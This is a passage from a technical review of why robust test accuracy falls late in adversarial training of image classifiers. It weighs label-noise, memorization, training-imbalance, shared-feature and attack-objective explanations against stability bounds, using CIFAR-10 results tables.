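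If label noise causes robust overfitting, robust test error might also fall again in very long training. In standard training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again. Dong and his co-authors found the same pattern in adversarial training at a fixed learning rate, where the robust test error of a WRN-28-5 started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network overfitted without a second fall, and a small network's error fell throughout. The stability bounds keep growing with the number of training steps, so they don't predict a second fall, although as upper bounds they are consistent with one.

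To correct the labels, the group replaced each label with a mixture of the original and the output of an adversarially trained teacher. They chose the mixing proportions, and how far to soften the teacher's output, by minimizing the loss on attacked validation images. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Labels | Best (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.35 | 41.42 |
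| Teacher mixture, fixed settings | 48.76 | 46.33 |
| Teacher mixture, tuned settings | 49.05 | 48.80 |

Better labels almost eliminated the fall in robust test accuracy and raised its peak by 1.7 points. This fits the label-noise account but does not rule out a stability explanation, because softer labels also discourage overconfidence, which could make training more stable.

### Memorizing individual images

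Noisy labels do harm only if the network memorizes them. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) showed that, with standard training on a simple version of the MNIST digits, adversarial error rose sharply as the share of wrong labels grew, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how much an adversarially trained network can memorize by randomly labeling every CIFAR-10 training image. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images. The same network did not converge with plain adversarial training, although both methods fit the true labels almost perfectly.

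They explained the difference with the same inequality as the 2022 stability bound, in which the attack can add up to 2εL_z to any change in the gradient. They also measured the change by moving the weights of an untrained network a short way in a random direction, attacking the images again and recomputing the gradient. The gradient changed abruptly even for tiny moves with plain adversarial training, and more gradually with TRADES and with standard training.

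The jumps in the stability theory occur in a real network. But here they stopped the network from fitting its training data, whereas in robust overfitting it fits that data too well. TRADES is also prone to robust overfitting, despite its steadier gradients. The comparison is incomplete, because an untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, which leaves the second term of the TRADES loss close to zero. Measurements after epoch 100 could look different.

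Dong, Xu and colleagues attributed robust overfitting to labels that put all the probability on one class. Some images naturally lie close to a decision boundary, and their attacked versions should have less confident labels. Their method penalizes overconfident predictions. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) attributed ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting to memorization of particular training patterns.

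Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tried to identify the training images responsible for robust overfitting. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds, and evaluated each at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack, and all 60 WRN-34-10 networks misclassified the same 1,559. Lee and Chung called these images robustly unlearnable and proposed that a network can fit them only by memorizing irrelevant noise.

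If this account is right, a distillation teacher that is confident about the unlearnable images should cause overfitting, and one that is uncertain about them should prevent it. As expected, a teacher taken from the best checkpoint reduced overfitting in a student of the same architecture, while a teacher from the last checkpoint made it worse. The 2022 bound does not explain why the choice of checkpoint matters so much, since the labels affect the bound only through worst-case constants.

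Lee and Chung also proved a version of the claim for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of two useful features. The theorem covers only on the order of log d unlearnable images, where d is the input dimension of one image patch. If the constants are 1, that is about 8 images for d = 3,072, whereas they counted thousands. They chose this setting partly because earlier work had found the lazy regime insufficient to explain robustness. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023) instead uses the neural tangent kernel, the standard tool for analyzing networks in or near that regime.

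### An imbalance between training and attack

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which updates the images. At a high learning rate the two reach a balance, and robust accuracy stays roughly constant. Lowering the learning rate lets the trainer fit finer detail, so it starts to memorize the attacker's perturbations.

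The harm comes from non-robust features in the perturbations. Earlier research found that images carry these faint patterns, which help predict the class but are easy for an attacker to alter. For example, the attack may add a faint cat pattern to a training picture of a dog. If the network memorizes this picture as a dog, it learns to associate the cat pattern with dogs. An attacker can then make the network mistake a new picture of a cat for a dog by strengthening the cat pattern already in it.

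Several experiments support parts of this explanation. The group collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a drop in the learning rate, these checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly, but after a drop they classified most of them correctly. The errors also reversed direction as described. When the network had often misclassified training images of one class as another before the drop (dogs as cats, for example), it tended to make more of the opposite error on test images afterwards (cats as dogs). Without a drop, there was almost no such correlation.

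The results of Wang and colleagues differ more clearly from the stability theory in how robust overfitting depends on ε. When they varied the training budget from 0 to 20/255, robust overfitting was worst at about 10/255 and became milder beyond that. They attribute the decline to very strong attacks, which produce perturbations that the network cannot memorize even at a low learning rate. In the 2022 stability bound, the ε term only increases with ε. Xiao and his co-authors saw robust accuracy fall faster as ε rose, but their largest budget was 10/255, about where Wang and colleagues found the peak.

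That term is only part of an upper bound, so changing the attack partway through training is a more direct test. Wang et al. raised the training budget from 8/255 to 10, 12 or 16/255 after the learning-rate drop and continued to test at 8/255. The larger budgets suppressed robust overfitting. With 12/255, the weight-averaged network exceeded 57% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but 16/255 harmed robustness. If larger gradient jumps were the main cause of the fall in robust accuracy, a larger budget late in training should have made it worse.

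The group's method, ReBAT, keeps an average of the weights and penalizes the network when its outputs differ from those of the averaged network. It also lowers the learning rate by a smaller factor. The next table gives their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs. They chose the best checkpoint with a validation set, so the last checkpoint occasionally scores higher.

| Method | ResNet-18, best (%) | ResNet-18, last (%) | WRN-34-10, best (%) | WRN-34-10, last (%) |
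|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.51 | 42.31 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| TRADES | 48.09 | 46.40 | 52.76 | 45.62 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 52.65 | 46.34 |
| Penalty on overconfidence | 50.12 | 49.09 | 52.88 | 50.56 |
| Self-distillation with averaging | 49.82 | 49.37 | 53.59 | 53.55 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09 | 49.85 | 53.32 | 53.38 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | 54.78 | 54.80 |

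ReBAT removes the fall in robust accuracy and reaches the highest peak for both networks. But self-distillation and weight perturbation, which came from other ideas, also remove nearly all of the fall, so a method's success against overfitting is weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

The table also does not fully fit Lee and Chung's account. A WRN-34-10 has less than a third as many unlearnable images as a ResNet-18, but with plain adversarial training its accuracy falls by 6.1 points, compared with 5.2 for the ResNet-18. The number of such images therefore cannot by itself determine how much a network overfits. A larger network may be better at memorizing the few that remain.

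### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, proposed that late in training the network discards useful features that several classes share. For example, wheels help to distinguish cars and trucks from birds, but a wheel on a car also raises the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only one class has. It then has fewer features to use when an attacker perturbs a new image.

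To measure this, they computed how much each last-layer feature contributed to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged the contributions within each class and compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two classes rely on features in the same proportions. The sum of the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs measures the use of shared features. In a ResNet-18, this sum fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, or from about 0.28 to 0.10 per pair, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. With knowledge distillation, neither the similarities nor the accuracy changed much.

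They also repeated the experiment with larger training budgets:

| Training budget | Shared-feature score, best | Shared-feature score, last | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

Wei and his co-authors attributed the milder overfitting at large perturbation budgets to lower starting accuracy, which leaves the network with fewer shared features to lose. The fall in accuracy shrinks from 5.3 to 3.2 points as the budget grows, but it hardly changes as a share of peak accuracy (11%, 12% and 10%). Part of the decline in overfitting therefore reflects the lower peak.

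These are correlations, and the theory behind them does not contain overfitting. The model has three classes and a linear classifier with two weights, w₁ for features that belong to one class and w₂ for features that two classes share. Every informative feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score on the attacked input, plus a penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). A short calculation gives the minimizer:

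w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = max{0, (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ}

The shared features lose an extra σ/√π because either of two wrong classes can have the highest score. When the perturbation budget exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, the classifier stops using these features, even though w₂ = w₁ would maximize the probability of beating any given wrong class under attack.

The formula describes the best weights for the whole population. It contains neither the number of training examples nor the training time, so it applies equally with unlimited data. It shows that minimizing this loss can sacrifice robust accuracy, but it does not explain why accuracy rises and then falls, or why 500,000 generated images remove the fall.

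### An attack with the wrong objective

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) also explains robust overfitting by a mismatch between loss and accuracy. Training minimizes cross-entropy because it is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it limits the error. But the attacker maximizes the same cross-entropy, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the error rises.

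Suppose there are ten classes. One perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.11, with 0.09 for one wrong class and 0.10 for each of the others. Another gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy loss is 2.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the usual attack, which maximizes this loss, selects the first even though only the second makes the network misclassify the input.

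Robey and his co-authors replaced the attacker's objective with a margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Their attack works in this order:

1. For every wrong class j, run a separate gradient attack that maximizes the score of j minus the score of the correct class.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.
3. Take an ordinary training step that minimizes cross-entropy on the resulting image.

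A positive margin means a wrong answer, so if the maximization is exact, the attack finds a misclassification whenever one exists. With ten classes, this takes nine attacks per image, one for each wrong class. The paper reports that the resulting training method is about as robust as standard adversarial training and does not show robust overfitting. It concludes that robust overfitting is an artifact of using the wrong objective in the attack.

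The 2022 stability bound would predict no such change, because the only property of the attack it depends on is the budget. The perturbation found by a margin attack can still jump when a different wrong class becomes the easiest target. If Robey and his co-authors are right, the fall depends on which perturbation the attack finds as well as on how large perturbations can be.

However, using the wrong objective in the attack does not by itself cause robust overfitting. ReBAT and the runs with generated images kept surrogate losses in the attack and still had almost no robust overfitting. The margin argument also does not cover new images, since a network can memorize training images attacked with either objective. In the three-class model of Wei et al., the attacker already maximizes this margin, and the trained classifier still gives up shared features.

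### Memorization is also instability

Memorization and instability are closely related because the expected generalization gap, in accuracy as well as loss, equals the average effect of swapping one training example. By the end of Wu and his co-authors' CIFAR-10 run, having an image in the training set therefore raised the chance of classifying its attacked version correctly by about 36 percentage points on average.

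More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, gave a lower limit on the gap when a model fits noisy labels. They considered regression with squared error. Let s² be the noise in the labels, r the training error on clean inputs and Λ the most that the prediction can change per unit of input. An attack moves each prediction by at most Λε, so the robust training error is at most (√r + Λε)². No model can have a population error below s². Hence

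robust gap ≥ s² − (√r + Λε)²

With s² = 0.10, r = 0.01 and Λε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06. If training reliably produces such a model, the average effect of replacing one training example must also be at least 0.06. Fitting noise therefore makes the algorithm unstable even if its gradients are continuous.

This limit falls as ε grows, and at ε = 0 it applies to standard training. It cannot explain why adversarial training overfits more than standard training unless the attack itself adds label noise, as Dong, Liu and Shang proposed. If it does, the label noise causes the instability, and the generalization gap follows from the stability identity. In the 2022 bound, the instability comes instead from gradient jumps on examples that both runs share.

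### Why does the fall follow the learning-rate drop?

The accounts conflict most clearly over timing. Wang et al. found no robust overfitting in a run without a learning-rate drop, but robust test accuracy fell whenever they introduced one. When they tried divisors from 1 to 20 for the learning rate at epoch 100, the fall grew steadily with the divisor. The 2022 bound, however, barely grows after epoch 100, and a larger divisor makes it grow even less.

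Dong, Liu and Shang saw robust overfitting at a fixed learning rate, which agrees with the constant-rate runs of Xiao and his co-authors and the early fall in robust accuracy on SVHN. These results conflict with the strict claim that the learning-rate drop causes the fall in robust accuracy. They fit a weaker version, in which a low learning rate or a very long run gives the network enough precision to memorize perturbations. Under this version, a run at a constant rate of 0.01 can memorize them from the start, without waiting for a drop.

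Small steps are not enough to cause the fall in robust test accuracy either. Adding generated images removed the fall under a cyclic schedule that also ends with a low learning rate. The memorization accounts can explain this, since an image that appears less often is harder to memorize.

Wei et al. tie the onset of robust overfitting to the training loss. They argue that the network begins to discard shared features once the robust loss is low enough, and that the learning-rate drop matters because it lowers the loss quickly. Two runs with different schedules should then start to overfit at a similar training loss, even if they reach it at different epochs. Wang et al. would expect the step size to matter even at the same loss, because it limits how finely the network can fit an image. Comparing checkpoints with equal training loss would help distinguish the two explanations.

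### Measuring stability directly

Measuring how much gradient jumps contribute to robust overfitting requires pairs of networks trained on datasets that differ in one image. Hardt and his co-authors trained such pairs in 2015, but without adversarial attacks. Xiao and his co-authors did not repeat the measurement for adversarial training. The main experiments behind the label-noise, imbalance and shared-feature explanations compare accuracies, class errors and feature contributions, not such pairs. Dong, Xu and colleagues made gradient measurements that are closer to what is needed, but they used untrained weights.

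If gradient jumps cause the fall in robust accuracy, two networks trained with the same random seed should separate even during steps on images that their training sets share, and keeping the attacked images fixed should slow the separation. If memorization causes it, the effect should depend more on which image is replaced. Replacing one of Lee and Chung's unlearnable images should change the network's predictions on that image and similar ones far more than replacing an image that every network classifies correctly.
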